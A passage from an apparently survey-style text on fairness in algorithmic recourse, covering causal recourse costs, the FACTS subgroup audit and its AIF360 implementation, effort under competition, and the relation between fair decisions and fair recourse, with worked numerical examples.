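Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings, measured in points, add up to at least 8. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 is 3 points short. If cost is the number of points she has to gain through her own effort, a distance-based audit puts hers at 3. But if each extra point of income also adds half a point to her savings, raising her income by 2 raises her savings by 1, so her true cost is 2.

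The error can differ between groups. If savings rose with income in her group but not in another, perhaps because members of the other group send spare money to relatives, an applicant from that group with the same record would have a cost of 3. The distance-based audit would assign both applicants the same cost.

To calculate causal costs, an auditor needs a structural causal model, in which each feature's equation combines its direct causes with a remainder that stands for everything unobserved about the person. The applicant's savings are half her income plus a remainder of 0.5. Her causal recourse cost is the cost of the cheapest action that gets her accepted once the equations have carried its effects through to the other features:

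$$r(v)=\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{cost}(\theta,v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(v_\theta)=1$$

Here v is her record, including her protected attribute, θ is the set of values that she changes directly, and v_θ is the record that results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' group-level definition requires the average causal cost to be the same for the rejected members of every group:

$$\max_{a,a'}\,\bigl|\bar r(G_a)-\bar r(G_{a'})\bigr|=0$$

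This is equal mean recourse with causal costs in place of distances, so unfairness to some members can still cancel out unfairness to others.

### A counterfactual twin in the other group

Their individual-level definition compares each person with a counterfactual twin, the same person as the model predicts they would have been in another group. The auditor infers the person's remainders from their record, switches the protected attribute, and recomputes every feature that depends on it. Recourse is fair if nobody's cost differs from their twin's:

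$$\max_{v,\,a}\,\bigl|r(v)-r(v_a)\bigr|=0$$

Suppose that, according to the model, the applicant's income would have been 1 point higher in the other group. Her twin has an income of 4 and savings of 2.5, a total of 6.5. Raising the twin's income by 1 would bring the total to 8, so the twin's cost is 1, half the applicant's.

Two groups can have the same average cost even when individuals would face different costs had they belonged to the other group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this with a model in which half of each group has the required qualification, but everyone who lacks it would have had it in the other group. The groups' average costs are equal, yet the classifier would have accepted every refused person had they belonged to the other group.

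The reverse implication fails as well. In one of their experiments, on 500 synthetic people with three features that influence each other, they compared logistic regressions with different inputs:

| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Gap in average causal cost | Largest gap between a person and their twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the protected attribute | 89.5% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
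| Only features that the attribute does not influence | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Those features and the true remainders | 89.5% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

The classifier in the last row is perfectly fair to individuals and has a smaller distance gap than the one in the first row, but its gap in average causal cost is larger. It keeps its accuracy only because the researchers generated the data and knew everyone's true remainder. The zeros in the last column also depend on people and their twins having the same actions available at the same cost. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this condition fails if the law bars a group from certain jobs, or if others discourage its members from applying.

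They also ran a case study on the Adult data, using a classifier that did not receive sex, age or nationality. They divided people into eight groups by those three attributes, sampled ten refused people from each, and computed costs for them and their twins. The average cost gap between a person and a twin was 24.32, and the largest was 61.53.

The largest gap is for an older woman from outside the United States who works 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action is to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an older American man, the lowest-cost action would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

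These figures depend heavily on the cost function. The woman's cost of 67 equals the number of extra hours, so one more hour a week counts about as much as one more level of education. Weekly hours in the data run from 1 to 99 and education levels from 1 to 16. Dividing each change by its feature's range gives costs of about 0.68 and 0.37. Her cost is still higher, but by a factor of about two instead of twelve. A causal model corrects for the effects of one feature on another, but the auditor must still decide how an hour of work compares with a year of study.

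The finding about which group is worst off is more robust. Older women from outside the United States are worst off by both average distance and average causal cost, although the best-off group differs between the two measures.

### Objections to the causal approach

Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model is unknown in practice. For the Adult data, they took a causal diagram from earlier studies and estimated its equations, assuming that no unobserved factor affects more than one feature. Data cannot confirm a claim about a particular person's counterfactual twin, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

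Raimondi and colleagues avoid using twins by comparing people in one group with similar people in the other, though they still use a causal model for the effects of each action. Their method also works when the classifier would have accepted the twin outright. In a synthetic dataset where group membership shifted one feature, the protected group's average cost was about twice the other group's across the whole dataset, but only about 1.5 times as high when they compared each person with the most similar fifth of the data. One likely reason is that matching people on a feature removes from the comparison some of the disadvantage that made the groups differ on it.

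Another objection, raised by Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, is that a model may not be able to switch race while leaving everything else in place, because categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace partly define each other. The paper instead uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the person's race or sex and all the equations fixed and vary the unobserved starting conditions. The auditor asks which different conditions would explain a favourable decision for this person as she is.

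To turn this into a cost, the auditor lists the features that represent a person's opportunities, and measures how far her present values, s, are from the values she has across all the alternative histories in which she gets the favourable decision:

$$\text{effort}=\mathcal L\bigl(s,\ P(S^*\mid \text{favourable decision},\ \text{her record})\bigr)$$

S* stands for her values in those histories, and 𝓛 is a cost function that the auditor chooses. The formula uses the whole range of successful records, whereas recourse cost normally uses only the one with the lowest cost. Group-level equality of effort requires the corresponding figure to be the same for each group.

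In a synthetic hiring example with age as the protected attribute, Bynum and colleagues found that effort was usually higher for one age group than for the other. They also simulated a version in which age-related circumstances had affected one qualification. In that version, individuals needed more effort to change a decision, but the group-level figures often fell.

Their method still needs a causal model, and it adds a moral choice about what counts as an opportunity. On law school data, they tested whether people had equal opportunities to reach each outcome. When they counted the entrance exam score among those opportunities, none of their predictors passed, not even a random one. A random predictor cannot remove a difference in scores that existed before the prediction.

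### Time, effort and a limited number of places

All of these costs assume that a person makes one change and then succeeds. Bell and colleagues model repeated attempts, in which other applicants improve too and the required score can rise, so someone can follow the advice exactly and still fail.

Their effort-to-recourse is the average total effort, over all attempts, of the people in a group who were refused and later succeeded:

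$$\operatorname{ETR}(G)=\frac{1}{|R_G|}\sum_{x\in R_G} C(x)$$

R_G is the set of those people and C(x) is the sum of the changes that person x made. Time-to-recourse replaces C(x) with the number of rounds between refusal and success, which needs no weights because a round is the same unit for everyone. Bell and colleagues divide the disadvantaged group's effort by the advantaged group's, but for time they take the difference between the two groups.

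They simulated 1,000 people competing for 100 places in each of 20 rounds, with 100 newcomers joining every round, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The score was the average of two features. The lower-scoring members of the disadvantaged group started between 0 and 3 standard deviations behind their counterparts in the advantaged group. The groups either improved at the same expected rate or one improved twice as fast as the other:

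| Group that improves faster | Starting gap | Effort ratio | Extra rounds for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Advantaged | 0 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| Advantaged | 3 | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Disadvantaged | 0 | 1.06 | −1.34 |
| Disadvantaged | 3 | 1.61 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the disadvantaged group improves twice as fast and makes 61% more effort per success, but succeeds at almost the same time as the advantaged group. In the third row, which group is worse off depends on the measure, because the disadvantaged group makes slightly less effort per success but waits over a round longer.

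Both measures leave out people who never succeed. Bell and colleagues report that counting those people's wasted effort did not change the findings. The simulation also takes each group's rate of improvement as given, so it shows the effects of unequal starting points and unequal effort, not how large either is in reality.

Competition can also make costs unequal when auditing each person separately would find them equal. Suppose lenders P and Q have one place each, and two refused applicants each have a cost of 1 at P. At Q, the first applicant has a cost of 2 and the second has a cost of 6. If the first applicant takes the place at P, the second has a cost of 6 at Q, and the total is 7. If the second takes it, the first has a cost of 2 at Q, and the total is 3. Auditing each applicant alone would give a cost of 1 for both.

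Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, study this problem with 200 applicants and 15 providers. They convert each cost c into a utility, e^(−γc), where γ sets how strongly costs count, and assign people to providers to maximize total utility. There were as many places as applicants, but the providers had unequal capacities, so some people missed their best option. On a credit dataset, total utility was 84.1% of what it would have been with unlimited places, and on COMPAS it was 83.2%.

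Maximising total utility favours people who already have low-cost options, so Khotanlou and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to people with low utility. On COMPAS, it doubled the utility of the worst-off person with a place, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced total utility by 3.4%. With their γ of 50, this doubling corresponds to a fall in cost from about 0.056 to 0.042, or roughly a quarter. They did not compare protected groups, but an auditor could do so by averaging the costs people face after the places have run out, instead of the costs each would face alone.

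## How is an audit run, and do the definitions agree on real data?

After settling on definitions and costs, an auditor still has to choose which subgroups to compare and which actions to test. FACTS, the auditing method Kavouras and colleagues published with their definitions, automates both choices by searching the data for combinations of features that many people share.

### From records to a ranked list

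Suppose a company's classifier has refused promotion to 400 men and 200 women, and has promoted 500 other employees. The auditor sets a minimum frequency of 1%. FACTS finds the combinations of features shared by at least 1% of the refused men (four men) and, separately, those shared by at least 1% of the refused women (two women). It uses fp-growth, a standard algorithm that finds frequent combinations without checking every possible one.

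A combination that passes in both groups becomes a subgroup. If 20 refused men and 8 refused women work full-time in sales, "full-time, sales" is a subgroup. If 30 refused women but only 3 refused men work part-time in sales, FACTS drops the combination because there are too few men for a comparison. The audit then doesn't assess those 30 women as a subgroup.

FACTS takes its actions from the people the classifier accepted. It runs the same search on the 500 promoted employees and keeps every combination that at least five of them share, on the reasoning that values common among accepted people are more likely to reverse a refusal. This explains some of the odd options in earlier sections, such as a capital gain of exactly $15,024 in the Adult census data, which at least 1% of the accepted people had.

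FACTS then matches actions to subgroups, testing an action on a subgroup only if the subgroup's description includes every feature in the action and at least one value differs. For the subgroup "full-time, sales", it would test a move into management, a change to overtime, or both. It would not test a move into management combined with a master's degree, because the description does not mention education.

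For each matched action, FACTS changes the records of everyone in the subgroup, reruns the classifier, and computes the share of men and the share of women who would now succeed. It uses these shares and the actions' costs to calculate a figure for each sex under each definition. The difference between the two figures is the subgroup's unfairness score, and FACTS ranks the subgroups separately under each definition.

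The output is a short written comparison. One example gives the condition (salespeople aged 41 to 50), the share of refused men and women who meet it (1.18% and 1.56%), and the success rate of each action for each sex. It ends by reporting bias against women under equal cost of effectiveness at φ = 0.3, with an infinite score.

FACTS tries every matched action, so the costs it reports are exact for the actions on its list. A separate local search for each person can give unstable costs. Cavus and Yardimci found that the gap between groups varied with the search method, so an audit that uses only one method can mislead.

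### The description limits the actions

Because of the matching rule, every member of a subgroup faces the same cost for the same action. The rule also means that a subgroup's description determines what its members can change. The description of the salespeople mentions only age and occupation, so FACTS tested only changes of age band and occupation on them. Women outside the 6.94% who could reverse the prediction with these changes might have done so by working longer hours or getting a degree.

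This can change an audit's verdict. The never-married white people aged 41 to 50 have an infinite score against men at φ = 0.7, because only the women have an action that works for enough of them. Their description does not mention capital gains. In the audit by race, the description of the never-married employees aged 35 to 41 included "no capital gain", and marrying and having a capital gain of $15,024 worked for more than 99% of them. If the older subgroup's description had also included "no capital gain", that action would probably have worked for over 70% of both sexes, and the infinite gap would have disappeared.

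An auditor can reduce the problem by testing every action on every subgroup. But the members of a subgroup would then start from different values on some features, so the same action could have a different cost for each of them, which Kavouras and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The census audit

For their main experiment, Kavouras and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the Adult data and ran FACTS on the other 30%. The classifier refused 10,205 people in that test set. They set the minimum frequency to 1% and used the arbitrary thresholds (φ of 0.3 and 0.7) and budgets (5, 10 and 18) described earlier. With sex as the protected attribute, the search produced 12,880 subgroups, more than the number of refused people.

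Three subgroups from the results show how much the rankings differ. Each cell gives the subgroup's rank, the sex that is worse off and the unfairness score. "Fair" means a score of zero.

| Definition | Never-married, 41 to 50 | Clerical workers | Salespeople, 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 2,950 (men, 0.11) | 10,063 (women, 0.0004) | 275 (women, 0.32) |
| Equal choice, φ = 0.3 | Fair | 12 (women, 2) | Fair |
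| Equal choice, φ = 0.7 | 6 (men, 1) | 1 (women, 6) | Fair |
| Budget of 5 | Fair | 2,806 (women, 0.056) | 70 (women, 0.3) |
| Budget of 10 | 2,350 (men, 0.11) | 8,518 (women, 0.0004) | 226 (women, 0.3) |
| Budget of 18 | 2,675 (men, 0.11) | 9,222 (women, 0.0004) | 272 (women, 0.3) |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, φ = 0.3 | Fair | Fair | 1 (women, infinite) |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, φ = 0.7 | 1 (men, infinite) | 12 (women, 2) | Fair |
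| Effectiveness-cost trade-off | 4,065 (men, 0.11) | 3,579 (women, 0.13) | 306 (women, 0.32) |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | Fair | 3,145 (women, 0.35) | Fair |

The sharpest disagreement is between two thresholds for the same definition, equal cost of effectiveness. At φ = 0.3, the salespeople tie for first place in the unfairness ranking and the never-married people count as fair. At φ = 0.7, the two subgroups swap places. An auditor who used only one of these thresholds would miss one of the subgroups.

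The salespeople also count as fair under equal conditional mean recourse, although the men's success rate is nearly six times the women's. The measure averages cost only over people who can reverse the prediction, which leaves out the 60% of men and 93% of women whom no listed action helps. Everyone else can reverse it by changing occupation, at a cost of 4, so the average is 4 for both sexes.

### Which rankings agree

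The appendix to the paper compares the rankings more systematically. With all their parameters and viewpoints, the definitions give 12 rankings of the 12,880 subgroups. For each ranking, Kavouras and colleagues took the subgroups in first place and calculated their average position in each of the others, divided by the last position in that ranking. A value near 0 means that the same subgroups are also near the top of the other ranking, and 1 means that they are at the bottom. Here is part of the result:

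| First place under | Subgroups in first place | Position under equal effectiveness | Under equal choice, φ = 0.7 | Under conditional mean | Under trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 1 | – | 1.0 | 0.058 | 0.0 |
| Equal choice, φ = 0.7 | 6 | 0.814 | – | 0.451 | 0.34 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness (macro), φ = 0.3 | 1,673 | 0.214 | 1.0 | 0.441 | 0.237 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness (macro), φ = 0.7 | 301 | 0.358 | 0.686 | 0.481 | 0.307 |
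| Equal conditional mean recourse | 764 | 0.723 | 1.0 | – | 0.83 |
| Effectiveness-cost trade-off | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.047 | – |

Four of the rankings are nearly the same. The top subgroup under equal effectiveness, a budget of 10, a budget of 18 or the trade-off is in the top 0.1% of the other three. That comparison uses only one subgroup per definition, but equal effectiveness and the budget of 18 also agree on the much larger sets of subgroups that tie under other definitions, where their average positions are never more than 0.08 apart. They probably agree because a budget of 18 covers almost every action on the list, so it hardly restricts anyone. Similar results under all four definitions are therefore not four independent confirmations of a finding.

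Conditional mean recourse ranks subgroups differently from the other definitions. The 764 subgroups that tie for first place under it are, on average, in the bottom third for equal effectiveness and near the bottom for most other definitions. A success rate of 2% in one protected group and zero in the other is enough to give a subgroup an infinite score, and so first place.

Kavouras and colleagues conclude from values far from zero that each definition is unique and non-trivial. The table supports the first claim but not the second, because a definition that ranked subgroups at random would also produce values far from zero. Whether a definition captures something worth measuring depends on the arguments for it.

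The values are also hard to compare between rankings, because dividing by the last position gives first place a different value in each one. Equal cost of effectiveness has few distinct scores, since many subgroups share the same cost gap. In the advertising data, its ranking at φ = 0.7 appears to have only two levels, infinite and fair, so a subgroup that ties for first place gets a value of 0.5. A reader who takes 0.5 to mean halfway down the ranking would wrongly conclude that the definitions disagree about that subgroup.

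### Subgroups that are worse for men

Kavouras and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of unfair subgroups under each definition and counted how many were worse for each sex:

| Definition | Worse for men | Worse for women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 39 | 1,040 |
| Equal choice, φ = 0.7 | 31 | 50 |
| Budget of 10 | 6 | 904 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness (micro), φ = 0.7 | 38 | 27 |
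| Equal conditional mean recourse | 540 | 565 |
| Effectiveness-cost trade-off | 61 | 1,156 |

Under equal effectiveness, 96% of the most unfair subgroups are worse for women, but the split is almost even under conditional mean recourse. One likely reason is that women more often have no working action, and the conditional mean leaves out anyone without one.

The figures for equal cost of effectiveness are less reliable. At φ = 0.7 in the micro version, 290 subgroups tie for first place, but the top 10% contains only 65. The software must have picked 65 of them, so reordering the same data could have changed the split between men and women.

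Kavouras and colleagues consider it important that FACTS found subgroups that were worse for men, because an earlier tool for auditing decisions reported only subgroups that were worse for women. They take this as a sign that FACTS resists gerrymandering, in which groups are drawn in a way that hides bias within them. Their main example, the never-married subgroup, is weak evidence for this. It has 61 women and about 80 men, with a gap of 11 percentage points between them. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from earlier is about 23 points for groups of that size, so chance could easily produce this gap even if the auditor had tested no other subgroup.

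### Race, criminal records and advertising

Kavouras and colleagues repeated the audit on the Adult data with race as the protected attribute, and on three other datasets: COMPAS, the Chicago SSL data, and the advertising data.

| Data and protected attribute | Refused people in the test set | Subgroups | Tied for first, equal cost of effectiveness (macro), φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 10,205 | 12,880 | 1,673 |
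| Adult, race | 10,205 | 16,621 | 1,731 |
| COMPAS, race | 745 | 995 | 51 |
| SSL, race | 11,343 | 6,551 | 371 |
| Advertising, gender | 273,773 | 1,432 | 427 |

Across the datasets, subgroups ranked first under one definition often ranked far lower, or counted as fair, under others. The top-scoring subgroups for equal effectiveness were mostly worse for non-white people in the Adult data (1,433 subgroups to 6), Black people in SSL (389 to 15) and women in the advertising data (123 to none). But in the Adult data with a budget of only 1.15, the top subgroups were more often worse for white people (50 to 24), and in COMPAS the top subgroups for equal choice at φ = 0.3 were worse for white defendants in 12 cases and for Black defendants in 8. Ties were the biggest problem in the advertising data, where 384 of the 1,432 subgroups shared first place under equal choice at φ = 0.7.

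### How much the rankings can prove

A minimum frequency of 1% admits very small subgroups when the dataset is small. The published COMPAS percentages imply that the classifier refused 195 white defendants, so two of them are enough for a subgroup. The subgroup ranked first under equal choice at φ = 0.7 consists of two white defendants and six Black defendants. For groups of these sizes, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold at the 5% level is 1.11. The gap between two shares cannot exceed 1, so this subgroup would pass the test even if everyone in one group had recourse and nobody in the other did.

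Whether a subgroup counts as fair can also depend on one person. Another COMPAS subgroup consists of defendants charged with a misdemeanour who have one juvenile offence of a minor category. Removing that offence from the record would reverse the prediction for three of the seven white defendants (42.86%) and, judging by the published gap, five of the eighteen Black defendants (27.8%). At φ = 0.3 only the white group has a sufficient action, so the score is infinite and the subgroup ties for first place. If the action had worked for one more Black defendant, the Black group's share would have been 33% and the subgroup would have counted as fair.

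An auditor who tests thousands of subgroups can correct for chance gaps simply by dividing the significance level by the number of subgroups. The salespeople's percentages are consistent with 78 men and 72 women. If the auditor tests only this subgroup, the threshold is 0.22, and the gap of 0.33 exceeds it. Dividing the 5% significance level by 12,880 raises the threshold to 0.42, which the gap does not exceed.

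This correction is probably too strict, because the subgroups overlap. Any combination of features that is frequent enough stays frequent enough when the auditor removes one. Five features describe the clerical workers, so all 31 non-empty subsets of those features are subgroups. Many of the 12,880 tests therefore repeat one another. Because of this overlap, one underlying pattern can also fill dozens of places near the top of the ranking.

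A better approach is to search one half of the test set and measure only the highest-ranked subgroups in the other half. For a single subgroup with 39 men and 36 women in the second half, a gap of 0.33 would still exceed the threshold of 0.31. Kavouras and colleagues did not do this. They also report only one random split of each dataset, so their results do not show whether the same subgroups would rank highest with a different split.

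The published rankings are for logistic regression, and they could look different for the more complex models that some lenders use.

Some of the published figures also conflict with each other:

- The results table gives the clerical workers a gap in effectiveness of 0.04 percentage points. In the printed list of actions, the gap is 5.5 points.
- In the audit by race, one action works for 70% of a group of white clerical workers, and none works for 30% of the non-white ones. The gap should therefore be more than 40 points, but the table gives 11.5.
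- For logistic regression with these actions, the micro and macro versions of equal cost of effectiveness should give identical scores. They produce equal numbers of ties in COMPAS and the advertising data, but at φ = 0.3 in the Adult data split by sex, 1,523 subgroups tie in the micro version and 1,673 in the macro version.

None of this affects the definitions, but it is a reason not to rely on any single published score.

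The data limit what the audits can show about real decisions. In the Adult data, the classifier only predicts income, so nobody applied for anything or was turned down. Marriage and age are powerful actions there because they are associated with higher income in census records, but a lender's model might not reward them. In SSL, the outcome is a score between 0 and 500, which Kavouras and colleagues split at 345 to get a yes-or-no decision. A different cut-off would have produced a different rejected group, and therefore different subgroups.

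### Other tools and what they measure

FACTS tests which listed actions work for a subgroup. Other tools start from accepted profiles or from directions of change, so they measure somewhat different things.

FACEGroup, the graph-based method from the section on costs, measures how many accepted profiles a group needs and how far its members must go to reach them. *FGCE* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version on a logistic regression, looking only at people the classifier had wrongly refused. In the Adult data, reaching all of them took 5 profiles for women and 12 for men, and the highest cost was 0.7 for women and 1.2 for men. The test of the later version included everyone an XGBoost model had refused, and men again needed more profiles (12, against 9 for women).

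That does not establish that the classifiers were harder on men. The published percentages for the later audit fit 65 women and 438 men, and the most difficult case among 438 people is likely to be more extreme than the most difficult case among 65. The costs below the maximum support this explanation:

| Share of the group to reach | Highest cost, women | Highest cost, men |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
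| 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.40 |

The costs are almost the same across groups for up to three quarters of each group. The audit also left out people with no feasible route to acceptance, so, like conditional mean recourse, it cannot detect whether one group's members lack recourse more often.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues also count how often each feature has to change, which can show why one group has a harder time. Among the wrongly refused people in the earlier version, relationship status mattered more for men, but in the later version it changed often for women and rarely for men. The two audits use different classifiers and cover different people, so it is not clear which difference caused the reversal.

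*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) falls between the micro and macro viewpoints. Everyone in a group moves in the same direction, for example towards higher income and lower debt, but each person moves only as far as they need to. The tool samples many directions at a fixed cost, picks the one that works for the most people, and then finds the shortest sufficient distance for each person. An auditor can plot the share of each group that succeeds against cost, much like the effectiveness-cost distribution. Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same random directions on both groups, because otherwise one group could appear to have an advantage only because better directions were sampled for it.

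They also warn that an audit can report a false gap or hide a real one if it fails to find the lowest costs. Suppose two groups are equally far from the decision boundary. If the tool finds the lowest-cost changes for one group but more costly changes for the other, the second group will wrongly appear worse off. If the tool overestimates costs for a group that really is better off, the gap can disappear.

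In a user study, Ley and colleagues gave machine-learning practitioners the output of either GLOBE-CE or AReS, an earlier tool that summarises recourse as if-then rules and that FACTS builds on. They recruited 24 people and analysed the answers of 16, eight for each tool. One model refused women more readily, but reversing a refusal was harder for men. Seven of the eight AReS users reported unequal recourse but none described it correctly, whereas seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users did. Ley and colleagues explain that the AReS rules did not show how many people needed each one. On another model, four GLOBE-CE users and no AReS users described the problem correctly. The samples are small, but the result suggests that an auditor should publish the list of actions with the number of people who rely on each.

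*CounterFair* (Kuratomi Hernandez, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses burden, the average cost of recourse, to detect bias, reduce it and identify the affected subgroups. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe it as choosing a set of counterfactuals that balances cost against fairness. This is useful for deciding what to recommend, but counterfactuals chosen partly for their fairness can make the groups' costs look more equal than their lowest possible costs are.

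Comparisons between tools depend on whose constraints define a possible change. Fragkathoulas and colleagues set their own constraints and checked each tool's proposed changes against them on the Adult data. With all constraints in force, 15.68% of the AReS proposals and 0.24% of the GLOBE-CE proposals passed, against 100% for FACEGroup. FACEGroup was guaranteed to score 100% because it picks its proposals from the graph that encodes those constraints. Given their low pass rates, many of the changes proposed by AReS and GLOBE-CE may still be unrealistic.

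### Running FACTS in AIF360

The open-source toolkit AIF360 includes FACTS, so an auditor does not have to program the method. The user supplies a trained classifier, a table of people's features and the name of the protected attribute. The software mines the subgroups and actions once, and the user can then scan them under any of six definitions, from either viewpoint where both exist. The defaults differ considerably from the settings in the paper:

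| Setting | Kavouras and colleagues, Adult data by sex | AIF360 default |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | 1% | 10% |
| Effectiveness threshold φ | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cost budget c | 5, 10 and 18 | 0.5 |
| Feature weights | 1 to 10, set by hand | 1 for every feature |
| Viewpoint | Micro and macro | Macro |

With a minimum frequency of 10%, the software would not find any of the three subgroups in the results table above, because each contains less than 4% of the refused men or women. A higher minimum avoids comparing groups as small as two and six people, but it hides smaller subgroups with real problems.

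The default budget of 0.5 can make an audit misleading. In the paper's cost function, changing a category such as occupation has a cost equal to its weight, so with every weight at 1, any such change exceeds the budget. On data made up entirely of categories, nobody in any subgroup could then reverse a decision within the budget, and a scan for equal effectiveness within budget would find perfect equality.

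The costs can differ too. The source code of humancompatible.explain, another toolkit that offers FACTS with the same options, leaves numbers on their original scale and treats no feature as ordered. A capital gain of $15,024 would then have a cost of 15,024, compared with about 0.15 in the paper, while marrying would have a cost of 2. The code also keeps impossible changes, such as a lower age, which Kavouras and colleagues removed. Users can freeze a feature or leave it free, but they can't let age increase without also letting it decrease.

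AIF360 provides some help with infinite scores. One sorting option ignores subgroups in which neither protected group has an available action, and another ignores those in which at least one group has none. The second option gives a cleaner ranking, but it removes the cases where only one group has an available action, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to see. Other options show the cost of each action or plot the effectiveness-cost distribution for each group.

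### Use on deployed systems

Published work from 2025 and 2026 still applies these definitions to benchmark data. Cavus and Yardimci sampled at most 50 refused people per group for each test on their five datasets, and Ezzeddine and colleagues used the definitions to train a recourse generator. There appears to be no published audit of a deployed lending, hiring or policing system with the FACTS definitions, although a company could run one privately.

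An outside auditor can calculate acceptance rates from a record of past decisions, but running FACTS requires the classifier's decisions on profiles that nobody has submitted, such as a saleswoman's record with her occupation changed to manager. The auditor therefore needs the company's permission to query the model, or a copy of it.

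## Does a classifier with fair decisions also give fair recourse?

The promotion example showed that two groups can have equal acceptance rates and unequal recourse. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, this happens even though every decision is correct. A lender approves a credit card for anyone with an above-average income, and the example stipulates that these are exactly the people who should get one. Both groups have the same average income, set to 0, but the variance is 1 in one group and 4 in the other. For normally distributed incomes, this gives:

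| | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Average shortfall among the refused | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Refused people within 1 unit of acceptance | 68% | 38% |

The average shortfall is σ√(2/π), where σ is the standard deviation, so doubling the spread of incomes doubles the average cost of recourse. The decisions satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration. They also satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that nobody's decision would change if they had belonged to the other group. In the causal model behind the example, someone with an income of −1 in the narrower group would have had −2 in the wider one. The lender would refuse them in either group, but in the wider one they would have to raise their income by twice as much to be approved. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that the classifier is counterfactually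 fair only because it answers yes or no. If it gave a probability of approval that fell with distance from the cut-off, the same person would get a different probability in each group.

Fair recourse does not guarantee fair decisions either, because a lender can refuse far more people in one group even when the average cost of recourse is the same for both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the two kinds of fairness complementary because neither implies the other.

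### Why a different cut-off does not help

In the credit-card example, wherever the lender sets a single cut-off, the refused members of the wider group are further from it on average. Recourse would be equal only if the lender approved everyone or refused everyone.

The lender could equalise the average shortfalls by using separate cut-offs. To bring the wider group's average down to 0.80, it would have to lower that group's cut-off to about −3.6. It would then approve 96% of the wider group and 50% of the narrower one, and nearly half of the wider group would get a card by mistake. In this example, a lender cannot have equal average recourse, equal acceptance rates and accurate decisions together.

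Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing the incomes instead of the classifier. Suppose a government pays 1.5 to every member of the wider group whose income is below −1.5. Nobody's decision changes, because the payment lifts no one above 0, but the gap in average shortfall drops from 0.80 to about 0.12. Whoever funds the subsidy bears the cost instead of the lender.

### When the two kinds of measure name different groups

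Van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022), in *Bursting the Burden Bubble?*, compared acceptance rates with the average cost of recourse on two small synthetic datasets and one real one. The real data are a random sample of 1,000 people from the Taiwanese credit dataset. In each case they trained a logistic regression without the protected attribute:

| Data | Acceptance rate, groups 0 and 1 | Average recourse cost, groups 0 and 1 |
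|---|---|---|
| Synthetic A | 50.0% and 50.0% | 11.6 and 4.65 |
| Synthetic B | 57.1% and 66.7% | 3.31 and 11.0 |
| Taiwan (women and men) | 96.7% and 94.8% | 1.38 and 0.94 |

On dataset B, group 0 has a lower acceptance rate, but group 1 has a higher recourse cost. Van Rosmalen and colleagues built the data to produce this conflict, so it shows that the conflict is possible but not that it is common.

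The Taiwanese result is less artificial but also less certain. The lender's model accepts women slightly more often than men, yet refused women face a recourse cost almost 1.5 times that of refused men. At those acceptance rates, the model refused only between 33 and 52 people in the whole sample. The search for counterfactuals was also random, so it may not find the nearest accepted profile. Van Rosmalen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be a measurement error.

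### Counting how many people are refused

Because measures over refused people ignore how many there are, Barrainkua and colleagues propose an acceptance-weighted cost, the same quantity as the FaiR-N version of burden:

$$C(G)=\mathbb E[\text{cost}\mid G,\ \text{refused}]\times\bigl(1-P(\text{accepted}\mid G)\bigr)$$

This still counts people whom the classifier was right to refuse. Barrainkua and colleagues find it especially troubling when qualified people have to change their records to make up for the classifier's mistake. Their main measure is therefore social burden, an idea they take from a 2019 paper by Milli and others on people who adapt to classifiers. It is the same average restricted to qualified people:

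$$B(G)=\mathbb E[\text{cost}\mid G,\ \text{qualified},\ \text{refused}]\times\bigl(1-P(\text{accepted}\mid G,\ \text{qualified})\bigr)$$

The last factor is one minus the group's true positive rate, which is the share of its qualified people who are refused. *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals* (2022) had already measured recourse costs for wrongly refused people alongside this share.

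Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, that 500 in each group are qualified, and that reversing any refusal has a cost of 2:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified but refused | 100 | 50 |
| Mean recourse cost | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptance-weighted cost | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Social burden | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |

The classifier satisfies equal mean recourse, but group 0's recourse cost is 1.5 times group 1's across all applicants and twice group 1's across qualified applicants.

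Barrainkua and colleagues trace a gap in either measure to three sources. The groups may have different acceptance rates (or, for social burden, different true positive rates), as in the table. The same change may cost one group more, for instance because its members have less money or free time. Finally, the refused people in one group may have profiles further from the boundary. In the credit-card example, the gap comes only from this last source. The groups have equal acceptance rates and costs per unit, but their acceptance-weighted costs are 0.40 and 0.80.

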